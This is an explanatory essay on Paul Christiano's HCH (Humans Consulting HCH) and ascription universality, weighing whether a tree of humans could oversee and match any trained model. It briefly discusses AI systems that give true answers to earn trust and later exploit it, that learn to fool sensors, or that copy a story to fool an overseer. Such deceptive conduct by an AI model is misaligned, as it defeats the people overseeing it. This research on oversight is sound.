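# Could HCH match any reasoner? Universality and the competitiveness of Humans Consulting HCH

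## What HCH is, and what it would mean for it to match any reasoner

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized system for answering questions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined it recursively in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), an essay he first posted in 2016. A person receives a question and can ask a machine questions of their own. The machine answers each one exactly as that person would if they also had the machine. Each subquestion therefore goes to a copy of the person, who can consult further copies, forming a tree. Christiano offered HCH as his best precise account of a person's "enlightened judgment". It is also the ideal behind iterated amplification, a proposed method for training AI systems.

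Even if everyone in a tree like this means well, the tree may not be very capable. Each person sees a small piece of the problem for a short time, and there may be effective kinds of reasoning that no number of such people can reproduce. If there are no such kinds of reasoning, HCH could in principle match any other reasoner of similar size, including an AI system whose developers ignored safety. In 2019 Christiano tried to spell out what "match" would mean here, and he named the property ascription universality.

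### A tree with a budget

The recursion need not end. Richard Kennaway, a commenter under Christiano's essay, asked how it would end, and another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that some people would make it fail. Someone who forwards every question unchanged, for example, creates an infinite tower of copies that do no work. But other ways of delegating do finish. Given a mathematical conjecture, the person at the top might notice that it would follow from lemmas A, B and C, and ask copies to prove each one. The copy working on A may ask for smaller lemmas, and so on until some copy far down writes out a proof and the proofs are passed back up. The tree can be very wasteful, since copies in different branches may prove the same lemma thousands of times without knowing it.

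A third commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that a circular definition can have several solutions, some of them odd, such as a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Christiano conceded that if the chain of questions never ends, specifying the person does not uniquely determine HCH.

A finite budget removes this trouble. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by the research organisation Ought, which worked on divided reasoning, gives each person 15 minutes and limits the whole tree to n calls to a person. Anyone who asks a subquestion passes on part of their remaining allowance of calls and gets back what the copy did not use. HCH is the limit as n goes to infinity. In Ought's example, where the task is 351 × 5019, the person at the top might ask for 300 × 5019 and 51 × 5019, receive 1,505,700 and 255,969, and add them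 to get 1,761,669.

Suppose everyone asks two subquestions, as in that sum, and the tree goes ten levels below the top. The levels hold 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 1,024 people, for a total of 2,047. Each person works for only 15 minutes, but together they do about 512 hours of work. That is 64 eight-hour days, or roughly three months of one person's job.

An HCH tree grows quickly as each person asks more subquestions. Cousin_it asked Christiano what a tree with ten levels could do if each person had a day and could ask ten subquestions. Such a tree would use about 1.1 billion person-days, or three million person-years. Christiano guessed that it could get from no calculus to general relativity if its members could also pass around references to data they had not read, but he added that most people were less optimistic. Cousin_it was also less optimistic, arguing that a day is too short to become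 fluent in calculus.

### Training towards the tree

Nobody can assemble 2,047 copies of one person, so HCH matters mainly as a target for training. Iterated amplification starts with a model that imitates a person passably. The person then answers questions with several copies of that model as assistants, which is slow but should give better answers than either would give alone. In the next step, called distillation, developers train a new model to produce the assisted answers directly. The person then works with copies of the new model, and the cycle repeats. If distillation lost nothing, each round would add a level, and after ten rounds a single fast model would answer as the person on top of a ten-level tree does. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Beth Barnes called this tree implicit and said that an alignment method needs it to provide an overseer that knows everything the model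 knows.

The method also has to be competitive, meaning that it produces a system about as capable as the best one built without safety constraints, at about the same cost. A company that can train a strong system the ordinary way has little reason to pick a safe method that yields a much weaker one, or an equal one at a hundred times the price. Even if that company decides not to train the strong system the ordinary way, a rival may do so.

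Christiano acknowledged that a version of HCH built on a prediction algorithm cannot be more capable than the algorithm, and he did not know whether it would be as capable. His intuition was that versions based on imitation are probably less capable, while a variant called max-HCH probably matches the algorithm. In max-HCH, an optimizer searches for the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting max-HCH. Because people judge answers instead of writing them, an answer can contain a step that nobody in the tree would have thought of, as long as a person with help can see that it is good.

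A different scheme searches for the answer that HCH itself would score highest. An earlier version of the essay, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, rates this scheme as much more likely to act well. But developers could not train it by conventional means, because nobody can supply HCH's scores as feedback.

### Ascription universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define what it means for a question-answerer A, such as HCH, to know everything that a rival reasoner C knows. C can be any computation, such as a chess program, a neural network, or the whole process of training one.

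A's beliefs are whatever A replies when asked. If someone asks A whether there are infinitely many twin primes and A replies "probably", then A believes there probably are. This is the right test for A because an answer that nobody can get out of A is no use to the people relying on A. It would be a poor test of belief in general, since it fails for anyone who lies or speaks another language.

The definition is much more generous in ascribing beliefs to C. Because C may not use language, the definition allows every "reasonable" ascription procedure, meaning any sensible rule for reading beliefs off a computation. For example, an onlooker can give a chess program a position, see its move, assume that it is trying to win, and work out what it must believe, perhaps that a certain line is won for black, or that a pawn is worth three tempi (moves gained). Another onlooker might assume that the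 program is trying to pass for a human player and read off beliefs about what humans do. A has to compete with both sets of beliefs, as well as those read off C's parts and those inferred from how C's output depends on the facts. For instance, if C returns 1 for the number 113,327 and would have returned 0 had that number been composite, then C in some sense knows that the number is prime.

Next the definition needs a way to call one set of beliefs better informed than another. Greater accuracy on every single question is too much to ask. Even someone who learns a true fact will find that a few of their other estimates move the wrong way. So Christiano brings in an observer with beliefs of their own and asks whom the observer would trust. Write E for the observer's expectations, E1 for A's and E2 for C's. Then A dominates C, for this observer, if

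E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

for every bounded quantity X and every "nice" property Φ. Here Φ is a piece of information about what A and C believe, and "nice" means roughly that it is simple and concerns a finite number of estimates, each with some margin. On the left is the observer's estimate of X after learning Φ. On the right is what the observer, after learning Φ, expects A's estimate to be.

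Let X be 1 if a bridge will hold and 0 if it will not, and let Φ be the information that A puts the chance at about 0.8 and C at about 0.3. The right side is then 0.8, and dominance requires the left side to match, so the observer must adopt A's estimate and give C's no weight. If the observer moves to 0.7 instead, they think C has noticed something A missed, and dominance fails. The two sides must also be equal for any other nice Φ, including information about what C believes about the steel, the river or last year's bridges.

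No fixed A could pass this test against every C, because there is always a bigger computation with more elaborate beliefs. Christiano therefore lets A's resources scale with C, and writes A[C] for the version matched to C. For a given observer and language, this family is ascription universal if, for every C, A[C] dominates every set of beliefs that a reasonable procedure ascribes to C. He wants A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C, and compares it to a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine with a modest slowdown.

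*Towards formalizing universality* describes two versions of A[C]. In the idealized version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and any optimization inside it is perfect, as in max-HCH with a flawless optimizer. In the practical version, the optimization is as imperfect as real training, but A[C] may use C itself as a hint. HCH might have interpretability tools that show what a network is computing and how that relates to its training data. Christiano does not expect a practical version to be universal unless its ideal counterpart is. He also thinks that none of his practical suggestions would plausibly work without some further mechanism, even if idealized HCH were universal.

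### How much larger the tree may be

"Slightly more powerful" is imprecise, and in the comments Wei Dai asked how much simpler than A a computation has to be before A should dominate it. Christiano replied that he was aiming for max-HCH with budget kn to dominate max-HCH with budget n, for some constant k greater than 1. He gave a similar target for HCH with advice, where an optimizer first finds the most helpful hint of a limited length and the tree then uses it to answer. HCH with advice and budget kn should dominate HCH without advice and budget n.

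The claim depends mostly on k being constant. If k were 3, 6,141 people should be enough to dominate the tree of 2,047, and three billion should be enough for a tree of one billion. If the number of people needed grew as the square of n, dominating the tree of 2,047 would take about 4.2 million, and the method would be hopeless for anything large.

Both targets compare a bigger tree with a smaller one, and neither mentions neural networks. Elsewhere, Christiano states the assumption for plain HCH as the claim that a tree with budget kN dominates any computation that a tree with budget N could simulate. This covers a trained network only if some tree of similar budget could simulate it.

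Ought notes that once people may pass around pointers, which are labels for data they have not opened, an HCH tree can run any program, with each person carrying out one step of a Turing machine. But the number of people needed may be absurd. A network with a billion weights does something like a billion multiplications each time it runs. Someone who can do a hundred of them by hand in 15 minutes would need ten million copies of themselves to reproduce one run. A better-organised tree might arrive at the same beliefs without copying the arithmetic, and Christiano has reasons for hoping so, but the kn target doesn't imply it, so one could accept the target in full and still doubt that HCH is competitive with a network.

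### Weak points in the definition

Christiano calls the word "reasonable" the biggest source of informality in his definition. As a guide, he says the ascription should not supply the hard reasoning itself. A program that prints "yes" to everything does not know Fermat's Last Theorem just because "yes" is the right answer. One commenter objected that nobody can deduce beliefs from behaviour in general, so the interpreter ends up prescribing them. Christiano replied that he assumes no fact of the matter about what C believes. He considers all reasonable readings at once, and the silly ones add no difficulty, because A has trouble only with beliefs that C did real work to get right. That seems a fair reply about silly readings, but it does not settle borderline ones, such as whether an atom-by-atom simulation of a room has beliefs about the people in it. A later post, *Universality and the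 "Filter"* (2021), tries to tighten the notion by requiring a causal link between the knowledge and the computation's actions, which excludes arbitrary extra facts.

In *Nuances with ascription universality*, Evan Hubinger found a different kind of gap. A training process might search for a clever strategy and then store the result in the network as something like a lookup table. No one would ascribe much belief to a table, so A could dominate the finished network while missing what the search had found. Letting C be the whole training process fixes this, and the definition permits it, but A then has much more to compete with.

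Dominance also depends on the observer. The definition requires only that a particular observer thinks A is better informed than C, although naively one would want A to be better informed in fact. Christiano defends this as the condition people need in order to expect A to cope with C. For example, they could expect that if C proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor that would work, A[C] will know about it. Wei Dai asked whether "expect" meant a probability above one half. The reply was that it meant something stronger, that C has no expected edge over A in spotting such things. C can still get lucky and be right about something that A thinks silly. So even if HCH were universal, it could lose to a rival on some questions, but the observer could not tell in advance which ones.

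The last difficulty is that A must know everything the observer knows. Let X be a random number that the observer has just thought up. A cannot guess it, the observer will not defer to A about it, and the equation fails for a reason unrelated to C. One commenter suggested requiring only that Φ add nothing once the observer has heard A's estimate of X. A reply in the thread gave a counterexample. Suppose A estimates one quantity at 0.9 and another at 0.1, and only the observer knows which of the two is X. A's estimate of X is then 0.5. Once the observer hears A's separate figures, they will estimate X at 0.9 or 0.1, so Φ adds a lot.

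This causes more than technical trouble for HCH. Christiano expects that people who read arbitrary, complicated messages will sometimes behave badly, so he would restrict what each person in the tree may see. But people use some of their know-how only on large inputs, so the restriction removes it from the tree while the observer still has it, and universality fails. One way out is to judge the tree from the standpoint of an observer who knows less. Wei Dai saw no reason to trust a less informed standpoint than one's own. Christiano replied that people should be fairly happy to learn that they would trust a certain AI to do well if they knew little chemistry, even though the AI might cause a disaster that any chemist would foresee. He regarded the dependence on an observer as an artifact of his approach. He thought a better definition would probably have to say what makes a belief justified,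 but he saw no immediate way to approach that problem.

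## The case that HCH could understand whatever a comparable computation knows

People who are hopeful about HCH often compare it to one person thinking for a very long time. One participant in an online discussion gave the example of choosing where to buy a house. The buyer is open to 200 cities, each with 20 neighbourhoods, and cares about 20 features of each neighbourhood, such as safety and price. At 15 minutes each, these 80,000 judgements would take one person about ten years of full-time work. An HCH tree can give each judgement to a different copy of the buyer. Other copies then combine the reports on each neighbourhood, and still others compare the 4,000 neighbourhoods in pairs until one is left.

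In the same thread, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked where people had got this idea. He saw no reason to expect HCH to do anything like long thinking. He thought it was more like an infinite bureaucracy, in which underlings think briefly and pass questions to their own underlings. The comparison to long thinking therefore assumes that problems break into small parts. The house example doesn't answer his objection, because house-hunting already divides into cities, neighbourhoods and features. Another participant replied that the comparison need not be literally true, and that what matters is whether a large team of non-experts could be as capable as an expert.

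Universality requires more than that, since the rival C can be any computation, including ones that don't resemble a person thinking. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano considers four kinds of computation whose beliefs HCH might have trouble matching. In three of them, C works roughly as machine learning does. It searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of past questions, then runs f on new ones. Suppose f labels photographs and has learned that a certain curve usually appears in pictures of dogs. Because f answered past questions correctly, people have a reason to trust it about a new photograph, even if nobody can say why the curve matters. So HCH can't dismiss f as a black box, and has to know whatever f's methods imply about the photograph.

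### Deduction

The easiest case is an f that reasons in explicit steps. It starts from axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that Bob's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying, and reaches an answer in a few deductions. If HCH can see the questions used to select f, it can follow the same deductions and check how well the axioms would have predicted the answers.

Suppose HCH gives a rule about Bob a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the rule then predicts 20 yes/no answers correctly. A true rule would always get all 20 right, while a worthless rule, no more accurate than a coin flip, would do so about once in 1,048,576 attempts. The odds that the rule is true start at 1 to 999, and multiplying them by 1,048,576 gives about 1,050 to 1, or a probability of about 99.9%. After only ten correct answers, the odds would have been roughly even. Once HCH trusts the rule, it can apply the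 rule to a new hand of poker and reach the same conclusions as f.

Christiano allows a universal reasoner to use an intuition simply because it works, so nobody in the tree has to know why Bob twitches. For example, mathematicians could trust Ramanujan's hunches about theorems after checking enough of them against proofs. The reasoner has to do more when the same hunches also suggest facts that nobody can check.

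This arithmetic has a weakness, because twenty correct answers support the hypothesis "this rule is right in the cases we can check" just as strongly as "this rule is right". If the hypothesis about checkable cases started at 1 in 10,000, ten times less likely than the other, it stays ten times less likely, and the probability that the rule is right everywhere is about 91%, not 99.9%. A commenter worried that the two might end up almost equally likely, at about 50% each, which would be unsafe in a scheme that relies on such inferences many times. Christiano asked where the 50% figure came from, and said that a process that is merely wrong in unchecked cases is probably not catastrophic. He worried more about a process with aims of its own, which gives true answers to earn trust and exploits that trust later. To match such a process, HCH must know what is going on inside it.

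### Modelling

Another kind of f predicts by simulation. It sets up a physical situation, uses a model of how things move to work out what happens next, and reads the answer off the final state. HCH can test the model against past data, as it tested the rule about Bob. But it may end up with a very good model and still not know what the model implies about the things people care about.

Christiano's example is an atom-by-atom simulation of a room containing Alice and Bob. Suppose Alice is about to leave because Bob has annoyed her. The simulation consists of the positions and velocities of more than 10^28 atoms, and nothing in it is labeled "Alice" or "annoyed". HCH could have all these numbers and still be unable to answer a simple question about Alice.

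To answer it, HCH needs a bridging hypothesis, a guess about how the quantities inside a computation correspond to facts that people can state. For example, HCH might guess that a certain cluster of atoms is Alice's hand. It can check this against other things it knows. If a camera recorded Alice opening the door, the cluster should have been touching the handle at that moment. The cluster should also stay attached to something that could be an arm. A wrong guess would pass many such tests only by luck, so evidence for a right one builds up as it did for the rule about Bob.

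HCH has to find the right guess before it can test it, and there are a great many ways to group 10^28 atoms. Christiano hopes this search is not much harder than the original search for the physics. C kept this f because it answered questions about the room correctly, so f must already contain part of the correspondence. For instance, to predict whether Alice will leave before Bob, f has to turn atoms into an answer about Alice. This argument is plausible for the kinds of question that C selected f on, but it is less clear how far it helps with other questions. A program can use the position of Alice's body to work out whether she has left, but that is little help in recognising annoyance.

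### Alien reasoning

People already understand deduction and simulation. Christiano expects that many other kinds of reasoning work well and would look strange to us, and he works through an invented example. In it, f uses a table of numbers, the matrix A, to forecast whether the stock market will rise today.

Each row and column of A stands for some proposition X(i), which is 1 if true and 0 if false. X(0) is the proposition that the market rises. The entry A(i, j) plays the part of the expected value of X(i)X(j), which is the probability that both propositions are true, and an entry on the diagonal is the probability of a single proposition. If the entries really are probabilities, they must obey certain constraints:

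- When X(i) is certain, the entry A(i, j) must equal A(j, j), since both are then simply the probability of X(j).
- Whenever the truth of X(i) and X(j) guarantees X(k), the entry A(i, j) can be no larger than A(i, k).
- The matrix must be positive semidefinite, because the expected square of any weighted sum of the propositions cannot be negative.

Many matrices satisfy all of these conditions. The program picks the one with the largest log determinant (the determinant is a single number computed from all the entries) and outputs A(0, 0) as its forecast.

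A small case shows why this isn't a crazy thing to do. Take one proposition that is certainly true, then the proposition that the market rises, with probability p, and the proposition that the central bank cuts interest rates, with probability q. Suppose a cut guarantees a rise. The matrix has rows (1, p, q), (p, p, q) and (q, q, q), and its determinant is

q(p − q)(1 − p).

The three factors are the probabilities of a cut with a rise, a rise without a cut, and neither. They add up to 1, so their product is largest when each is one third. The program therefore assigns a probability of two thirds to a rise. It spreads probability evenly over the possibilities left open, as a sensible person with no other information might. With hundreds of propositions, the result need not reduce to counting cases in this way.

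Past market data can test only the forecast of two thirds, but the matrix also contains a probability of one third for a rate cut. If f has forecast well for years, an observer may reasonably think that the other entries in the matrix carry information too, and HCH then has to know what they mean. The rows have no labels, so HCH again needs a bridging hypothesis.

Christiano thinks HCH must be able to infer that a strategy works from the fact that it has worked. He doesn't rely on HCH working out why maximizing the determinant leads to good forecasts, because finding such an argument could be much harder than finding f, and a version that people could follow might be far longer than f. He also doubts that every good strategy has a clean argument in its favour.

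That inference quickly leads to the conclusion that "f makes good predictions". Extending it to the rest of the matrix is harder, and here Christiano appeals to the simplicity of explanations. Suppose HCH has found a way to label the rows. It must now explain why the matrix obeys constraints that make sense under those labels and why the matrix's forecasts come true. It could make two separate claims, that the labels fit the constraints and that maximizing the determinant happens to produce good forecasts. Or it could explain both facts with the single claim that, under these labels, matrices with high determinants tend to describe the real world.

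Both explanations predict the same successful forecasts, so only their prior probabilities can favor one over the other. If the two separate claims were independent and each had a prior of one in a million, their joint prior would be one in a trillion. A single claim with a prior of one in a hundred million would be 10,000 times more likely. If the single claim is true, the whole matrix describes the world, so the entry for the rate cut is informative too.

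Christiano hopes that the single explanation is simpler exactly when people would, on reflection, believe what the matrix implies. He admits that the discussion is speculative and he has no formal account of Bayesian reasoning that applies here. The numbers above illustrate how the argument is supposed to work, and nobody has derived them from a real program.

### A process that designs another process

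In the last case, trust doesn't come from a record of success. A programmer who writes a theorem prover may trust it after very little testing, because it outputs only proofs that pass a proof checker. A trained agent might likewise reason its way to a new strategy and adopt it without testing it. HCH then can't count past successes, because there may not be any.

When a designer f produces a design g, an outside observer trusts g because they trust f, and f has reasons to think g will work. If HCH already matches f, it knows those reasons. This gives it a better starting point for trying to match g, since it has f's knowledge as well as the observer's. Hubinger's lookup table in *Nuances with ascription universality* fits this pattern, since the search that filled it in had reasons for each entry.

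Christiano is "tentatively optimistic" about the case of agents that design other agents. This seems reasonable as long as HCH has matched the first designer, f. If HCH missed something about f, it may not understand why the agent f designed, g, works, and g may go on to design something else.

### What universality would buy

If HCH were universal, developers could use it to supervise the training of other systems. Arbital's *Informed oversight* explains that an overseer may reward the wrong actions even if it is smarter than the system it oversees. In one of Christiano's examples, a system that is supposed to write an original story copies one from a book. The overseer may be a much better judge of fiction but not have read that book. A universal overseer would know about the copying, because the system that did it knows.

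More formally, let U(a) be how good an action a is, and let the overseer's reward for a be its expectation of U(a). If the agent picks action a1 over a2 because a1 earns the higher reward, then the overseer expects a1 to be better. Universality means that we adopt the overseer's estimates even after learning what the agent believes, so we must expect a1 to be better too. This assumes that, even in situations unlike those in training, the agent keeps choosing whatever the overseer would reward, which universality doesn't guarantee.

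An overseer who doesn't know what the system knows also makes the trained system less capable. If the system can predict that an odd-looking change will protect a computer network, but the overseer can't, training won't reward the system for making the change. Developers who skip this kind of oversight can reward the system whenever the network appears safe. They then benefit from everything the system knows, but risk training it to fool their sensors.

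Adam Shimi, who wrote a long explanation of Christiano's definition in 2020, concludes more broadly that if HCH can work out why an unsafe computation is very good at a task, then HCH can use the same strategy and should do equally well. This would let developers use methods they discovered by unsafe means without running a system whose knowledge is partly hidden from them.

HCH could have all the knowledge in a network and still perform worse, because a strategy that takes the network little computation may take people a lot of work. But HCH can use tools. Christiano points out that linear regression, a standard way of fitting a line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although running it is much easier than designing a linear model by hand. HCH can use such a tool freely. An overseer that takes a lot of computation may also be practical if it isn't needed very often.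 Christiano reckons that one taking ten times as much computation as the agent should score fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions.

### Whether good heuristics have explanations

Shimi notes that Christiano's reasoning relies on the conjecture that every good heuristic has a simple enough explanation, which Shimi believes. Christiano doesn't expect a clean argument for every strategy that works, as the matrix example shows, and wants HCH to learn from success instead.

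Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, distinguishes induction from the belief that mathematics has no unexplained coincidences. If 11% of the first million digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10%, someone reasoning by induction would expect the excess to continue. Someone who believes there are no such coincidences would expect a reason for the excess, but that reason might not imply that it continues. Shimi's conjecture is a belief of this second kind, and Christiano's inference from success is closer to induction.

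Even so, Christiano still needs explanations of some kind. Induction supports f's forecasts about the market, but it doesn't show which row of the matrix represents the rate cut. To identify that row, HCH needs a labelling that is simpler than a list of everything it has to account for. So HCH may not need to know why a heuristic works, but it needs a fairly short account of what the heuristic's parts stand for. If some successful programs have no such account, and an observer would still trust their hidden beliefs, HCH isn't universal.

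In *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) later tried to make a belief like Shimi's precise. The paper concerns reversible circuits, which turn strings of 3n bits into strings of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. Take n = 10. About a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random circuit should turn about a thousand of them into outputs that also end in ten zeros. The chance that it does this to none of them is roughly e^−1024. Some circuits have this property for an obvious reason, such as one that flips every bit and so turns ten final zeros into ten final ones. ARC conjectures that there is always a reason, in the sense that a single efficient checker could accept every circuit with the property when given a suitable short hint, but would reject 99% of random circuits whatever the hint.

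ARC says it may lose faith that neural networks are explainable, and change direction, if the conjecture is false. But the conjecture's truth would only partly support the case for HCH, because ARC wants explanations that algorithms can use and doesn't require that people understand them. The people in an HCH tree, however, must be able to work with an explanation, at least in pieces, and say in ordinary language what follows from it.

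ARC has since moved further from human understanding. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) describes a programme that aims to predict a network's outputs from its internal structure better than one could by running it on random inputs. A failure that occurs once in a billion inputs will probably not appear in a million samples, but the structure may show signs of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) sets out a hoped-for method that would follow a network through training and record structure as it forms. This closely resembles the practical version of universality, in which the overseer uses the rival's training as a hint. Finding the explanations is still a recognised difficulty. It is the subject of the first of three critical essays by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, which Hilton (2025) recommends in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

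Interpretability research offers some encouraging evidence. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that a network's own neurons are its understandable building blocks, and reports that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. If so, HCH would start its search for bridging hypotheses already knowing what many of the neurons represent.

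How much this matters depends on the version of HCH. An idealized version with a perfect optimizer can find the best bridging hypothesis without effort, and people only have to recognise it as good. A practical version has to search for it with imperfect tools, and would need the further mechanisms that Christiano has yet to supply. Of the four cases, he worries least about processes that design other processes. He is "much more worried" about opaque computations that "just work", which give HCH a record of success to learn from but no reasoning to follow.

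## The case that insight and tacit skill do not break down into questions

The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan left nearly 3,900 results, many of them new, and credited his gift to his family goddess. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu asks whether an HCH tree could match an AI theorem prover that reasoned as Ramanujan did. Zhu accepts that people working in explicit steps can verify such results, since mathematicians have now proved nearly all of Ramanujan's. But Zhu sees no reason to expect explicit steps to reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them.

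### A street of houses

Zhu's example is a puzzle about a street with houses numbered 1 to n, where the numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as those to the right. The street has 50 to 500 houses, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solves the puzzle for streets of every length. He said that he knew the answer was a continued fraction as soon as he heard the problem, asked himself which one, and then the answer came to him.

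The numbers to the left of house x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to its right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives n(n + 1)/2 = x². Multiplying by 8 and rearranging turns this into

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

This is an example of Pell's equation. It makes the fraction (2n + 1)/2x very close to √2, and cutting off the continued fraction for √2, 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)), gives such fractions: 1/1, 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every second one, starting from 3/2, solves the equation. The fraction 99/70 gives a street of 49 houses, which is just too short. The fraction 577/408 gives n = 288 and x = 204. The next solution has 1,681 houses, so this is the only answer in the range.

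An HCH tree could find this without any insight. There are 451 possible values of n, and if one person can test ten of them in 15 minutes, 46 people can test them all in that time. One of them will notice that 288 × 289/2 is 41,616, which is 204². But this solves only one puzzle. Ramanujan saw at once what solves the whole class, and Zhu doubts that a tree could do that.

One reader thought the anecdote made Ramanujan sound stranger than he was. An experienced mathematician might spot Pell's equation within a minute, and the step from there to continued fractions is standard. Bruce Berndt, who has proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, believes that Ramanujan worked out every step. Even his famous remark about the taxi number 1729, the smallest number that is a sum of two cubes in two ways, repeated something he had written down years before. If this is right, Ramanujan's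 insight came mostly from practice. That only partly helps the case for HCH, because a person with 15 minutes can't first spend thousands of hours on continued fractions.

### Matching a reasoner without imitating it

Zhu assumed, "perhaps erroneously", that a universal HCH would have to reproduce Ramanujan's intuitions. Christiano's definition only requires that an observer prefer HCH's estimates to the prover's. If the prover announces 288 and 204, HCH can check the answer with a little arithmetic. If the prover announces a theorem that nobody can prove yet, HCH can trust it based on the prover's record, as it would any other intuition that has worked.

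This works when there is a prover to consult, but if HCH is meant to replace the prover, something still has to come up with the continued fraction. Christiano suggested that a brute-force search could replace insight, with people judging the candidates it finds, much as in max-HCH. But a powerful search might find answers that fool the judges, so the difficulty moves from having the idea to judging it securely. A commenter objected that brute force sacrifices speed. Christiano replied that the tree was not meant to be fast, because distillation turns its answers into a fast model.

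The tree could also run the prover's program, with each person doing one tiny step, and would then output every theorem that the prover does. But the person at the top could report only what the program printed, and would not know what the program's internal quantities meant. HCH's beliefs are whatever it replies when asked, so a tree like this may lack much of the knowledge in the program it runs. It would also carry out any harmful plan in the program, and nobody could notice.

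A comment on Zhu's post made a more cautious proposal about Filtered-HCH, a variant of HCH that screens out computations it judges to be problematic. For a computation done by a tree with budget N, the checker could have kN steps to understand it, for some constant k, and reject it if that wasn't enough. This seems much easier to achieve than universality, but it would make the system less capable, since a checker that rejects everything it can't follow would reject Ramanujan's best ideas along with the dangerous ones. The commenter did not think Christiano was arguing for this weaker version.

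### The cost of taking a program apart

Wei Dai guessed that HCH would match the prover by working out how the prover worked and then reasoning the same way. He found this plausible, but he didn't see why it should be quick. Christiano assumes that HCH needs only a constant multiple of its rival's budget. Wei Dai thought the budget needed could easily grow faster than that, because HCH has to disentangle an opaque algorithm and may need new theory to explain why it works. To understand a prover like Ramanujan, for instance, HCH might first need a good theory of logical uncertainty, meaning a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has proved or disproved.

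For a rival with a budget of 2,047 people at 15 minutes each, a factor of 10 means 20,470 people, or about two and a half years of one person's working time. If the number of people needed grows as the square of the rival's, the total is more than 500 working years.

Cryptography suggests that understanding a trained network could be even harder. Winer notes that most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them after training would be hopeless. This is a worst case, since ordinary training isn't designed to scramble anything, but it explains why ARC wants to watch a network's structure as it forms.

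Researchers have also tried to work out how trained networks compute their answers, and have failed to fully understand even some very small ones. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network that picks the second-largest of ten numbers correctly 95.3% of the time, but did not fully understand it. The researchers found neurons that track the largest number so far, and others that track the largest while leaving one number out. They used this idea to build a somewhat larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to those in the handmade one.

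This makes full understanding look hard to reach, but HCH may not need it. ARC counts a network as explained when it can work out the network's accuracy from its weights, without using a sample of test cases. A person can easily find the second-largest of ten numbers, so the 432-parameter network may contain no knowledge that HCH lacks, even though nobody can say exactly how the network works.

Christiano drew much the same distinction when Wei Dai raised the subject again. Wei Dai had noticed that if an overseer understands everything a model is doing, training the model amounts to programming it by hand in small steps, which seemed unlikely to compete with ordinary machine learning. He asked whether the overseer might only need to make sure that the model isn't doing anything malign. Christiano answered that the overseer has to understand which facts the model "knows". This is narrower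 than understanding everything the model does, but it covers harmless facts as well as sinister ones. The reply removes part of Wei Dai's worry about the amount of work involved, but it doesn't show that the remaining work grows only by a constant factor.

Two large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team described its shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more immediate problems. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand its models' mechanisms fully, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that its priorities have "shifted substantially" over the past year. Lindsey attributes the change to current safety work needing interpretability now, so it is better evidence that the work is urgent than that full understanding is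 impossible.

### People who have only a day

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already raised a different objection to the idea in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He imagined copies of someone who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics, and who is bright enough to reach algebra within a day. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimization if each stopped after that day.

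That is a way of training neural networks that uses second derivatives, which describe how the slope of the error changes as the weights change. A network with a million weights has a trillion of these, too many to write down, so the method uses them without listing them. Yudkowsky picked it because it has no simple metaphor. A second derivative is a bit like acceleration, but he thought no metaphor would let someone who doesn't really know calculus use the method in a design, and that such a person would be very unlikely to invent one anyway. He expected the copies to succeed only by blindly operating a machine that did the thinking for them. He called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after the philosopher John Searle's story of a man who follows rules for handling Chinese text without understanding it. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that copies with an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel.

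Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the person think for as long as they like. He expected that even people with little time would eventually converge on good enough answers. He also thought experiments could settle the matter. In 2018, machine learning could not invent new algorithms, but he thought it could do things that looked to him even harder than inventing Hessian-free optimization, and he wanted to know which simpler tasks Yudkowsky would consider impossible. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, wrote in a summary of the debate that he had a weak intuition that many important tasks don't decompose easily, but he too was optimistic that experiments would resolve the question.

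The length of each person's turn matters a great deal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found it plausible that 100,000 scientists with a week each could replace one scientist with a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could replace one scientist with a week, even with about 40,000 times as many working hours in total. In a week, a scientist can spend a day or two learning what others have found and then build on it. Nobody can do that in ten minutes, so the knowledge has to be spread over many people who each understand only a small part of it.

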